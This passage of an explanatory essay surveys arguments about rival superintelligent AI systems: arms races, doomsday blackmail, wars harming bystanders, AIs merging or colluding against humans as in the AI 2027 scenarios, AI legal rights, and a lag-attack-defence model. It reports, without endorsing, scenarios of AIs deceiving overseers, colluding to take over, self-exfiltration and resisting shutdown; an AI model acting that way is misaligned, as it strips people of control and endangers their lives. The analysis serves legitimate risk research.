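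Supporters of the coalition idea could answer that people should help B only enough to keep it level with A, never enough to win outright, because B will need their help as long as A survives. Britain followed roughly this policy in Europe for centuries, backing whichever coalition opposed the strongest power on the continent. But Britain could roughly estimate the size of the French army, whereas people would have to judge which of two superintelligent systems was about to get ahead while both had reasons to mislead them.

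### Protection from a tyrant

Rivalry might also guard against a single system that serves only a few people, a danger that Duettmann thinks has received too little attention. An organisation with ultimate power would attract fierce competition for its top positions, and the people most willing to be ruthless would often win. They could then permanently impose their values on everyone else. Such an organisation would also have fewer people looking for flaws in its AI than a field of competitors would, which might make it easier for the AI to deceive them. Duettmann adds that, historically, rule by a single power has tended to come with totalitarianism, severe human rights abuses and even genocide.

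Some of the people building powerful AI share part of this fear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) includes global totalitarianism among AI's main dangers. He also said in an interview, reported by Fortune (2026), that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was becoming concentrated in AI, "almost overnight, almost by accident". But his essay calls for strict export controls on critical hardware, which would hold some countries back, so he does not conclude that every rival should be equally strong.

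Duettmann also sets out the case against spreading power. If many groups had AI that could help design biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, any one of them might threaten civilisation, and a single authority could at least try to watch them all. She admits it is hard to weigh these dangers against those of central control, and says only that several powers might be the lesser evil. Part of her answer is better defence, and her example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs. Its designers proved mathematically that the components stay isolated, so an intruder who breaks into one does not gain control of the others. Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

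In a standoff, where only two or three parties have the most capable systems, the danger from many small attackers is less serious, and two parties are enough to protect against a world tyrant. But rivalry does not necessarily help the people a tyrant already rules. American power did not free Soviet citizens during the Cold War, and both superpowers supported dictators who took their side. The rivalry did preserve places to escape to and another way of life for people to compare with their own. AI could weaken even that protection, since a government that could watch every citizen all the time would make escape and revolt much harder than they were in East Germany.

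## The view that rivalry would end in war or wear safety away

Some pessimists worry mainly that a standoff could break down and people could die in a war between machines. Others are more concerned about a standoff that holds, because the systems might spend decades diverting resources from human welfare to their contest with one another.

### Why rivals would arm themselves

Some subgoals, such as staying switched on and getting more computers, help with almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described several such "drives" in 2008. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, add the drive to acquire weapons. They define a weapon as anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, which includes computer viruses as well as missiles.

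An AI whose goal covers the whole Earth or has no end date will sooner or later get in the way of its owners, a government, another AI team or another AI. Any of these might stop it, so it needs the means to defeat them. An AI with no urge to maximise anything faces the same pressure, because it could lose to an AI that arms itself. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such AIs to civilians who give up their varied lives and put on a uniform in wartime.

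This argument applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. For example, an AI whose only task is to run a port until 2040 could leave its defence to the port's owners. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that an AI that doesn't seek to dominate the world would probably have little effect on it. But a system that can retaliate can matter a great deal in a standoff, even if it doesn't seek to dominate. Their case that rivals would arm is therefore stronger than their case that rivals would try to conquer one another.

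Turchin and Denkenberger think the kind of weapon an AI would use depends on how close its rivals are in capability. An AI far ahead of everyone else might take over with something like microscopic robots and kill nobody. If takeoff is slow and the rivals are nearly equal, each would have to invest more in cruder and more destructive weapons. This counts against the hope that equality between AIs would keep humans safe.

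In the companion paper *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger call an AI "young" if it is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent. A young AI would be short of time, since its owners might switch it off or another team might launch a competitor. If 100 teams were spread evenly over two years, their AIs would arrive about a week apart. With five teams, the average gap would be about four months, so a young AI would be under less time pressure.

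An AI in a hurry might choose simple and brutal methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, releasing a basic biological weapon or spreading a virus through the world's robots. If it doesn't know where its rivals are, a global catastrophe could work better than searching for them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Turchin and Denkenberger cite, thinks an AI would be more likely to seize existing weapons than build new ones, because building them would attract attention.

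Turchin and Denkenberger add that the attacker would need an independent energy source and a safe location. As Sotala pointed out, an AI that still relied on people to run its power stations would endanger itself by killing them, though it might attack anyway if it was in immediate danger.

Threatening a catastrophe might be more useful to an AI than causing one. Herman Kahn's doomsday machine would destroy the world unless everyone gave in to its owner. Turchin and Denkenberger think even a benevolent AI might build one. Suppose it values the survival of everyone now alive at 1 unit, and the future it could create by taking control at 1,000. If blackmail has a 1 percent chance of working and otherwise ends in extinction, it is worth 10 units on average, so the AI prefers it to leaving people alone. Designers could prevent this by capping the value the AI places on any future, or by forbidding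 such gambles.

Two AIs, A and B, could make disaster certain if each built a doomsday machine. If A's machine goes off unless A controls the power grid on Friday, and B's goes off unless B controls it, at least one machine will go off because they can't both control the grid. Neither AI would want to build its machine after learning about the other's, so the danger is greatest if they build them at the same time or in secret.

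### Whether rival maximisers have to fight

In the most extreme version of the pessimistic view, powerful AIs would fight a "battle royale" until only one was left. If one AI's goal were to turn all matter into paperclips and another's were to turn it all into staplers, they would need the same atoms. Even a new version of the same AI would be an enemy of the old one if its developers had changed its goal from red paperclips to blue ones.

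Such an AI might have to attack early. Suppose that within a year its chance of overpowering humanity will double, but the number of equally strong competitors, including itself, will triple. Its chance of being the final winner will then fall by a third, so it should attack now even if its odds are poor. People would see a series of clumsy, failed attacks, which would at least warn them. If the AI's own strength grew faster than the number of competitors, it would wait, and people might get no warning.

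But two AIs that want the same atoms may prefer to share them. If they are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting and 50 percent from an even split. Millidge suggests that AIs could share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. In the strategy games he uses as a comparison, players usually end up in two evenly matched alliances that fight until the game ends, but an AI could care about its total resources as well as about winning.

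Some AIs would have limited goals, and one that wants only ten million paperclips can leave nearly everything else to others. Trade could also give an AI a reason not to destroy its rival, for instance if one is better at designing chips and the other at building power stations. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents trade and cooperate only while they gain more that way than by force, so peace lasts only while conquest remains difficult. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, also accepts that single-minded AIs would have less to trade than humans, who want many different things at different times.

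The two goals would be completely incompatible only if the paperclip AI cared about preventing staplers as well as making paperclips, or valued fighting for its own sake. So the battle-royale argument doesn't show that maximisers must fight. They might still fight if neither could trust the other to keep a deal, which a later section discusses.

### How a benevolent system could become a military one

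Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that sincerely wants to help people could also become dangerous. To protect people from other AIs, it would need the power to defeat those AIs, so at first it would behave much like a paperclip maximiser. It would prefer not to hurt anyone, but it might decide to sacrifice some people if it might otherwise lose and it expected its victory to help billions. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to how communists justified millions of deaths by promising an ideal society that never arrived.

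Two benevolent AIs might even arm against each other. If they had identical goals, one could switch itself off, and if their goals were close enough, they could merge. But each would have to be sure the other was telling the truth, and an AI could show its rival fake source code. They might also disagree about what is good for people; Turchin and Denkenberger point out that Christians fought other Christians during the Reformation.

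Preparing for war might change what an AI values. An AI with excellent weapons and little experience of negotiation may turn to violence whenever it has a problem, much as a country's arms industry may lobby for military action. It might also never consider it safe to disarm. Even after defeating every known rival, it could worry about its own copies or aliens. The Soviet Union spent an enormous share of its resources on its armed forces while claiming to put workers' welfare first.

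The comparison with an arms industry is only partly convincing. Arms companies lobby because their owners and workers have their own interests, but a single AI with one goal might have no such factions. It would also have a reason to stop its goal from changing. Even so, a benevolent AI could neglect people without its values changing. As long as a rival can destroy it, buying weapons before hospitals may be the best way to protect people, and in a standoff this could continue indefinitely.

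Stanisław Lem's detective novel *The Investigation* contains a passage about a Cold War between computers, which Turchin and Denkenberger quote in English. One character predicts that both superpowers will hand military planning to ever larger electronic brains. Each brain will first demand a bigger brain, and will soon ask for loans and more steel. A parliament that stops to debate a request will let the other side get ahead, so parliaments will lose the power to decide.

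Even perfectly aligned AIs could cause such a disaster if they served hostile principals, the people or organisations whose wishes they carry out. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI that cooperates with its owners to grow faster than one that has to escape from them. They also think the owners most interested in power would probably be military. If one army's AI tried to kill everyone outside country A and another's tried to kill everyone inside it, together they would be trying to kill all of humanity. In a more likely case, two generals order their AIs to disable each other's power supplies, and thousands of hospital patients die although nobody meant to harm them.

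The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is less pessimistic about this case. After a long discussion with readers, it argues that humanity could survive several superintelligent AIs under human control if only a few governments had them. The Cold War gives this some support, because leaders on both sides wanted to live, but less if the AIs would have to act before leaders could decide.

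### How people would die

A war between AIs could kill many people who were not its targets. Turchin and Denkenberger note that AI hardware may be located where people live, and that AIs at war would probably hide and spread out, which would make precise attacks difficult. Suppose B knows that A's spare copies are somewhere in a region with forty data centres, but not which ones. B might cut off the whole region's electricity, which would also stop hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators. If the blackout lasted several months rather than a few hours, it could kill a great many people through hunger, thirst and disease.

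Attacks on communication networks could stop payments and food deliveries far from any data centre. Bombing a chip plant might kill only its workers at first, but it would make other damaged equipment, including the power grid, harder to repair. Millidge suggests that an AI might use a biological weapon against the staff of competing AI projects; if the disease were contagious, it would also spread to other people.

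Some weapons could harm the entire world. Smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, which would ruin harvests in countries outside the war. A self-spreading cyberweapon could also get out of control. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI might release autonomous weapons and then stop working because of a bug, and the weapons could go on killing with nobody to call them off.

One AI, A, might also attack people because its rival, B, cares about them. Nuclear strategists call an attack on what the enemy values, such as its cities, a counter-value attack. A could pressure B by threatening to release a deadly virus, a threat that would be pointless if B didn't care about human life. In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a possible weakness of systems with good values. One aligned AI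 among misaligned rivals could therefore protect people, as the previous section described, but it could also make them useful hostages, whom A would have a reason to keep alive but not to treat well.

People could also die because an arms race took the resources they needed. Suppose A and B each use 30 percent of a region's electricity, which leaves 40 percent for people. A increases its share to 40 percent to get ahead, and B does the same. That leaves people with 20 percent, half of what they had, even though neither system meant to deprive them of electricity.

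A war could start too quickly for anyone to intervene. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a global war would take only half an hour with nuclear weapons, and they think AIs might go from stable competition to open attack in minutes or even milliseconds. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading helped to cause. Each AI might answer the other's cyberattack with a stronger one. People have caught false alarms in nuclear warning systems, but they might not have time to catch one in a conflict between AIs.

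The number of deaths would depend mainly on whether the AIs could limit their attacks to each other's software. Turchin and Denkenberger say that the AIs might fight with cyberattacks, economic pressure or physical weapons, and that a physical war would be the most dangerous for people. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, lists AI-enabled warfare as a route to global catastrophe but links human extinction most directly to losing control of advanced AI. That distinction seems reasonable, because even a war that destroyed the power supply of whole continents would probably leave survivors.

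### Threats and deliberate suffering

An AI might also threaten to make people suffer. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two AIs that both claim to value human life. One threatens to torture people unless the other switches itself off. If the second AI refused, the first might carry out its threat so that others would believe its later threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. It considers several kinds of deliberately inflicted suffering to be among the largest s-risks in expectation. Expected size is severity multiplied by probability, so even a very improbable outcome can rank highly. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. Suffering on this scale might require AIs to settle space or create vast numbers of digital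 minds, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer.

DiGiovanni also thinks that aligning AI with human intentions would not be enough to prevent s-risks. An aligned AI could still be threatened, and its human principal could order it to threaten others. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants developers to design more cooperative AIs, which would help even if extreme suffering is very unlikely.

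### What a long standoff might do to values

Even if the systems avoid war for decades, competition could still make them less safe. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including AIs. Species that act selfishly towards other species usually have an advantage over species that help others. Hendrycks therefore expects the most successful AIs to pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

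For example, suppose systems A and B start with equal capacity, and either could double it every year by reinvesting everything. B does this, while A diverts 5 percent of that investment to human welfare and grows by 95 percent a year. B will be 29 percent larger than A after ten years and about three and a half times as large after fifty. If A diverted half, B would be almost 18 times as large after ten years. No real system could keep doubling for fifty years, but the example shows how even modest generosity could become a serious disadvantage.

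The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Value erosion* describes a process in which countries, companies or AIs that lock in bad values eventually spread through competition. Millidge gives the example of AIs that colonise space. Those that spend part of their effort helping humans would build fewer ships and might end up with less of the universe. He also thinks AIs could become less aligned even without competition. They would keep learning from one another, and even if their opinions changed at random, most changes would take them further from what humans want.

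Natural selection applies less clearly when there are only two or three systems and none of them dies. It could still operate inside each system, which would have to choose between different copies or successors. A system might also deliberately devote fewer resources to people when it fell behind. *Instrumental succession* argues that AIs and their controllers would have strong incentives to keep acquiring resources and improving their capabilities in a competitive world. But a standoff could reduce this pressure, because a system with a secure second strike may be safe even from a rival twice its size, which would leave it free to keep helping people.

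Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful races from contests in which good values are a disadvantage. If two AIs build huge arsenals but would both prefer smaller ones, an agreement could leave both better off. He thinks better technology may make such agreements easier. An agreement is less useful if one side's values make it a stronger competitor.

He explains this with the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from Paul Christiano. An AI that wants people to be happy could copy everything a paperclip maximiser does to gain power, and differ only in how it later used the resources. If this were always possible, good values would not put it at a disadvantage. But it might refuse to lie, or take time to think about whether its plans were right. Carlsmith's hardest case is a "locust", which only wants to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1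 percent sooner, and unlike the paperclip maximiser, it would not agree to avoid such waste.

One commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, in which case locusts would do much less damage. Carlsmith is less sure. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, including a way to stop locust-like AIs from arising or becoming powerful, though he fears this could lead to totalitarian control. The limits would be especially hard to impose in a standoff, because a locust that was already one of the armed parties could retaliate.

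Millidge doubts that competition always destroys good values. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, but no single kind has replaced all the others. He argues that human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved through competition, because groups that cooperated could defeat individuals who didn't. AIs might cooperate better than humans, since they could communicate faster, remember past behaviour for longer and perhaps read one another's thoughts.

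According to Millidge, such values are likely to develop when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from cooperation, and meet repeatedly. Two or three AIs in a standoff could satisfy all three conditions. They might still not develop anything like human morality, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could calculate when cheating would benefit it instead of following a general rule against cheating. Humans would not be roughly equal in power to the AIs, so the AIs could learn to treat one another fairly without extending this to humans, just as people who are honest with their neighbours may still eat pigs.

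## The view that the systems would settle with one another at human expense

Peace between rival AI systems could be as bad for people as war between them. If two systems can make a deal that both trust, neither needs human allies, and together they can take whatever people own. Writers who expect this outcome think people are wrong to hope they can play the systems off against each other.

### Why peace might be cheap

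The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the basic argument in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and put up with missed deals, because each side hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must keep supervising managers and staff with their own interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI to pursue an agreed mix of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would have to check it only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

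The two AIs' successor would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an AI values it. If the functions are *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>, the average is *wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>, where *w* is a number between zero and one that the AIs settle by bargaining. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

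AIs that could not merge might each rewrite their goals to match the agreed mix, with a trusted third party checking that none of them cheated. Dai noticed that this process could stop when only two AIs were left, because there would be no third party to check them. The result could then be a standoff.

Dai used the argument against Robin Hanson in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson had compared people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, but they can live well if the locals respect their property. Hanson hoped robots would respect people's property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws for that. According to the summary of a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, *The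 Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, law is useful to people partly because they forget things, have favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value it.

### How several systems could become one

Suppose system A controls 50 percent of the world's resources, system B controls 30 percent and people control 20 percent. A and B each use a fifth of their resources to guard against the other, which leaves 40 percent of the total for A's goal and 24 percent for B's. People matter because their help would make B as strong as A.

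A and B then build a successor and hand over their combined 80. Since they no longer need to guard against each other, the successor can put 50 toward A's goal and 30 toward B's, which leaves both better off. People still have their 20, but they now face a single system with four times as much, and there is no rival system left for them to help. If the successor uses up 4 in taking their share, it ends up with 96 and can put 60 toward A's goal and 36 toward B's. The world has gone from multipolar to unipolar without any war between the AIs.

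Maximizing a weighted average of the two goals would not necessarily produce the 50–30 split. Suppose each unit of resources is always worth the same to either AI, and the weights are 5/8 for A and 3/8 for B. The successor would then spend all 80 units on A's goal, which scores 50, compared with 42.5 for the split. B would not agree to that. It could insist on fixed shares, or on a lottery with a 3/8 chance of getting everything. If both goals had diminishing returns, maximizing the average could lead to a split. So even AIs that can build a perfectly loyal successor have to agree on what it should do. A later section covers how such bargaining can fail.

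### Why people might be left out

*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this reasoning to misaligned AIs. It says it is hard to predict whether there will be several comparable AIs. If there are, they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly oversee the building of a successor. It argues that people could not join such a deal because they could neither design a mind that the AIs would trust nor tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

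Hanson's hope also relies on reputation, since an AI that robbed people might frighten its trading partners. The supplement's reply is that nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Two AIs could keep every promise to each other and still treat human property as free to take. This is plausible, but it assumes that each AI knows the other sees people as hens. If one AI were unsure whether the other robbed people simply because they were weak, it might worry about what would happen if it fell behind.

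Another page of the supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, describes a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children have a chest of treasure and reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The same problem affects David Brin's plan to pay AIs for informing on one another. According to the supplement, the danger would be greatest just before people built an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned AIs would be about to lose their last chance at most of the universe's resources.

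Even if the AIs could not read each other's minds, they could leave people out of their negotiations. A tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other would have a similar problem if its leader met each side once a month while the two sides' diplomats met every day. Between his visits, each power could learn what he had offered the other, make a better offer, and trade the matter against a dispute elsewhere. The tribe would miss most of the negotiation, even if the powers hated each other far more than they disliked the tribe. Two AIs that think thousands of times faster than people could go through thousands of proposals while a government was reading the first.

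Two AIs that reason in very similar ways might reach a settlement with little communication, because each could work out what the other would do. Two old friends questioned separately by the police might invent the same alibi in this way, while a third suspect who knew them less well would tell a different story and get caught. This idea is more speculative, because two systems can both be excellent reasoners and still want different things from a deal.

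### The colonial analogy

One of Dai's readers pointed out that European powers fought one another constantly, yet still divided much of the rest of the world among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to put down the Boxer Rebellion in China, and by the end of 1914 several of them were at war with each other. Native Americans did not benefit from the laws that kept the peace between European states.

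Critics answer that this history contains at least as much rivalry as cooperation. The colonisers raced and fought each other for territory, and local peoples chose sides, with very different results. In North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, although the United States expelled most of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s. Siam did better still, remaining independent partly because Britain and France both preferred a buffer between their colonies, but it had to give up territory to both.

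The analogy therefore supports a weaker claim than Dai's, that rivals can agree to exploit a third party without trusting each other much. But the European powers never merged, and a weaker country could sometimes survive while they stayed divided. Their agreements also failed to prevent the First World War. If AIs can cooperate only as well as European governments did, people might first be exploited and later face a war between the AIs.

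### Two imagined deals

The scenario *AI 2027* describes such a settlement in its darker ending. An American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 are both misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and in 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Agent-5 warns American generals about terrifying Chinese weapons, the Chinese AIs give Beijing the same warning about America, and both governments let their AIs build robot factories and arms. In 2029 the two countries sign an apparent peace treaty, under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces both systems. Consensus-1 embodies a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and it later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

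The scenario also explains how two enemies could make such a replacement without trusting each other, by installing the new AI gradually on both sides. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30 percent done, it would have to fight the treaty-bound AIs on 30 percent of its own machines as well as all of its rival's. Either side could hide data centres, but once most of its machines ran the new AI, that AI would be bound to hunt for the hidden ones.

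AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a follow-up in which people do better. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it. The Chinese AI that receives it is also misaligned, and the two combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation. They later estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, an aligned American AI. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter for the United States and its allies, who also keep Earth.

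Elara-3's side would probably win a war, yet it accepts a smaller share than its strength would justify. It does so because a war would kill many people and because, like the people it represents, it prefers a modest share to the risk of losing everything. The Chinese government does worse. Its AI never mentions the agreement on space, and the regime eventually falls.

These stories are not evidence that AIs would behave this way. Each step in *AI 2027* reflects its writers' judgement about what would happen next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project, found the follow-up a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he said similar events often happen in the team's war games. The two stories do show how much can depend on whether an aligned AI is strong enough to take part in the negotiations.

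### Whether the deal would hold

A and B's successor is valuable to them only if it pursues the agreed goals, so they would have to solve the alignment problem, which people have not solved. *AI 2027* accepts this, treating a jointly designed successor as impossible today but easy once someone can align a superintelligence. An AI's values may also be spread through a huge network of learned numbers, so it might not be able to state its own goals precisely enough to put them in a contract. The AIs would probably be better than people at this work, but they might still not be able to do it by the time they could hurt each other.

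This means there could be a period when AIs are strong enough for a standoff but cannot yet merge safely. Merging would probably become easier gradually, starting with limited deals that each side could check. The length of this period is unknown, and it could be short if AIs do most of the research.

Inspection may also fail because A has a hidden copy that never agreed to the deal, even if the code it shows B is real. Governments and companies would also have reasons to stop a rival's AI from reading the system they had built. In some ways, deals may even be harder for AIs than for people, because a program can copy itself and disappear, while a person who breaks a contract has only one body, which the police can find.

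The two sides may also be too unequal to agree. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2 and might soon be able to defeat it. It is not obvious why Agent-5 would share the world with such a rival unless the weaker side could reliably retaliate after an attack.

Some of the AIs might refuse to join a settlement that harms humans. If a few are at least partly aligned, they share human welfare as a goal, whereas each misaligned AI has a different goal. The partly aligned AIs could therefore find it easier to form an alliance, although the others might unite in response. Refusal helps only if the AIs that refuse are strong enough. If an aligned system has 40 percent of the world's power and two misaligned ones have 30 percent each, the misaligned systems can merge and outweigh it.

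Dai thinks some safety measures could make this worse. Many researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change them. A corrigible AI could not easily merge with one that refuses human control, because the merged system would have to be either corrigible or not. The corrigible AI would then miss the gains from merging and might fall behind. But the same obstacle would stop it from giving up human control without permission.

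### Legal rights as a reason for peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein want to change what people and misaligned AIs gain from peace with each other. In a commentary for LawAI, they argue that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict. People will want to switch off or reprogram an AI that uses resources for its own goals. The AI has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly.

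Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 50 if both keep the peace and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 60 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because it gets 60 instead of 50 if the other keeps the peace and 20 instead of nothing if the other attacks. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib describes peace in this simple game as the two sides ignoring each other. The AIs might collect resources elsewhere, perhaps on Jupiter.

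Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They think a bare right not to be harmed would achieve little, because it gives neither side anything to lose. Contracts would let humans and AIs make many small trades and build a relationship that a war would destroy. If trade adds 30 to each side's gains from peace, keeping the peace is worth 80 when the other side does the same. Each side then does better by keeping the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to keep it. Trade does not remove the danger of war, but it allows peace to last if both sides expect it to.

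A second AI weakens this argument. If A can get nearly everything it needs by trading with B, trade with people might add only 5, so peace with them would be worth 55, while attacking them would again be worth 60. Rights would also let AIs accumulate property, and after some years they might no longer need to respect anyone else's. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement compares human ownership to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, an arrangement few people would expect to last long.

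Salib and Goldstein reply that people could have something to sell even if AIs were better at every job, because an AI that does a job itself gives up other work it could have done. For example, an AI might want to find prime numbers but be short of processors. In one hour, a processor can either find 1,000 primes or maintain ten racks of servers. A person needs ten hours to maintain the same racks. The AI can find 1,000 more primes by hiring the person, and in return it could offer something it can easily make, such as a vaccine.

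But people also need food, land and energy. If the resources that support a person for those ten hours could instead run a processor for two hours, long enough to find 2,000 primes, the AI would do better to take the resources and maintain its own servers. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade might stop benefiting both sides at some point. They think people might be fine if AIs could get energy from space almost as cheaply as on Earth, but might be doomed if covering the whole planet with solar panels were by far the cheapest option.

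### What would make people a necessary party

To avoid losing out in a deal between AIs, people would have to be able to spoil it or provide something the AIs could not easily get elsewhere. They can do both while power stations and chip factories depend on their work, but not once robots can replace them. Any settlement would therefore have to be made before then and include something that still protected people afterwards. A legal promise alone would not be enough, but an aligned AI with a secure second strike might be, because its rivals would have to keep offering terms it would accept.

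People could also be useful as the third party that Dai found missing when only two AIs were left. Each AI would have reason to distrust an inspector built by the other, but both might accept human inspectors who could visit data centres, count chips and check that cables were unplugged. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, inspectors from several countries do roughly this during the first months of the treaty, while factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1. The inspectors would have to understand what they were looking at and resist bribes and manipulation by both AIs. Even if they did, they would be needed only until the AIs had built a reliable replacement, which takes less than a year in the scenario.

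## Whether a lead of months would be decisive

Two AI systems can bargain, fight or hold each other in a standoff only if the second survives until it can protect itself. With a few months' head start, the first might disable it before then. The first system's chances depend on how quickly it can attack, how quickly the second can prepare, and how far the first pulls ahead while both are still improving.

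### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein address this question with a simple Lag-Attack-Defence (LAD) model. The first system goes through takeoff and then needs time to plan and carry out an attack. The second begins its takeoff later and then needs time to prepare a defence. If the attack arrives before the defence is ready, it permanently disables the second system and the outcome is unipolar; otherwise, the attack fails and the outcome is multipolar.

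Let TT be takeoff time, AT attack time, DT defence time and LT the lag between the start of the two takeoffs. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the first system can attack at TT + AT. The second has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. The first system therefore wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Both sides of the inequality contain TT, so it cancels and leaves AT < LT + DT. A ten-year takeoff and a ten-day takeoff therefore lead to the same outcome if the other three times are the same. This is surprising at first, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom both gave great weight to the speed of takeoff. Speed could still matter indirectly, for example if a faster takeoff produced a system that needed less time to attack.

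Takeoff time cancels only if both systems take equally long. If they don't, the first system wins when AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁), where TT₁ and TT₂ are the two takeoff times. Suppose the lag (LT) is 60 days, an attack (AT) takes 30 and a defence (DT) takes 3. With equal takeoffs, the first system wins with 33 days to spare. But if the second system's developers have stolen the first one's research and its takeoff lasts 50 days instead of 90, the right-hand side drops from 63 to 23, and the defence is ready in time. An alignment tax might instead slow the second system's takeoff, which would have the same effect as a longer lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this change to the model simple but prefer the version with fewer unknowns.

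Since nobody knows the real times, they also treat each one as a normally distributed random variable. They give no units, but days are a natural reading. In one case, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The lag plus the defence time then exceeds the attack time by 57 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the first system is almost certain to win. In the other case, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The lag plus the defence time then falls short of the attack time by 12 days on average, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the first system's chance of winning is about 0.3 percent.

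The 0.3 percent figure is so low partly because the assumed uncertainty is small. If the lag and the attack time each had a standard deviation of 15 days, the chance would be 29 percent. Someone who doesn't know whether an attack would take a week or two months can't reasonably get such a low figure from this model.

If defence takes longer than attack, the first system wins even if the second starts only a minute later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this could well happen in a cyberattack. Suppose the second system's software has 100 flaws, and each side has time to find one at random. The defender then has only a 1 percent chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. If the defender has time to find and repair 95 of them, an attacker who finds one at random has only a 5 percent chance of being able to use it. The attacker therefore has the advantage when both sides make a small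 effort, but this may reverse as their efforts grow. If the second system's developers had already used earlier AI to repair most of their software, the system would have much of its defence before its takeoff began.

The lag depends on how many projects there are and how smoothly they progress. More projects mean smaller gaps between the leader and the rest. If progress comes in unpredictable jumps, the second project may take a long time to make the jump that the first has already made.

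The simple model also leaves out second strikes. In it, a system whose defence comes too late loses, even if it could still retaliate from hidden copies.

### How growth changes the value of a lead

In the simple LAD model, being much more capable than its rival helps a leader only by reducing the time it needs to attack. Bostrom gives an example in which a large gap in capability could matter a great deal. A project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months of slow progress followed by three of fast progress. Its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach its fast phase until month 15. The leader therefore gains much more from the same six-month lead in month 12 than in month 8. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff matters if the chance of victory depends on relative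 ability.

Suppose the rival is four months behind and both systems' abilities grow exponentially at the same rate. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 2<sup>4/12</sup>, or about 1.26, times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, times as capable. The ratio stays the same while growth stays exponential, but the absolute difference keeps increasing.

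With other kinds of growth, the ratio changes over time. The table gives the leader's ability as a multiple of its rival's, again with a four-month lag. In the faster case, ability first doubles after 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the slower case, each system's ability grows every year by the amount it started with.

| Months since the leader started | 4 | 12 | 20 | 23 |
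|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
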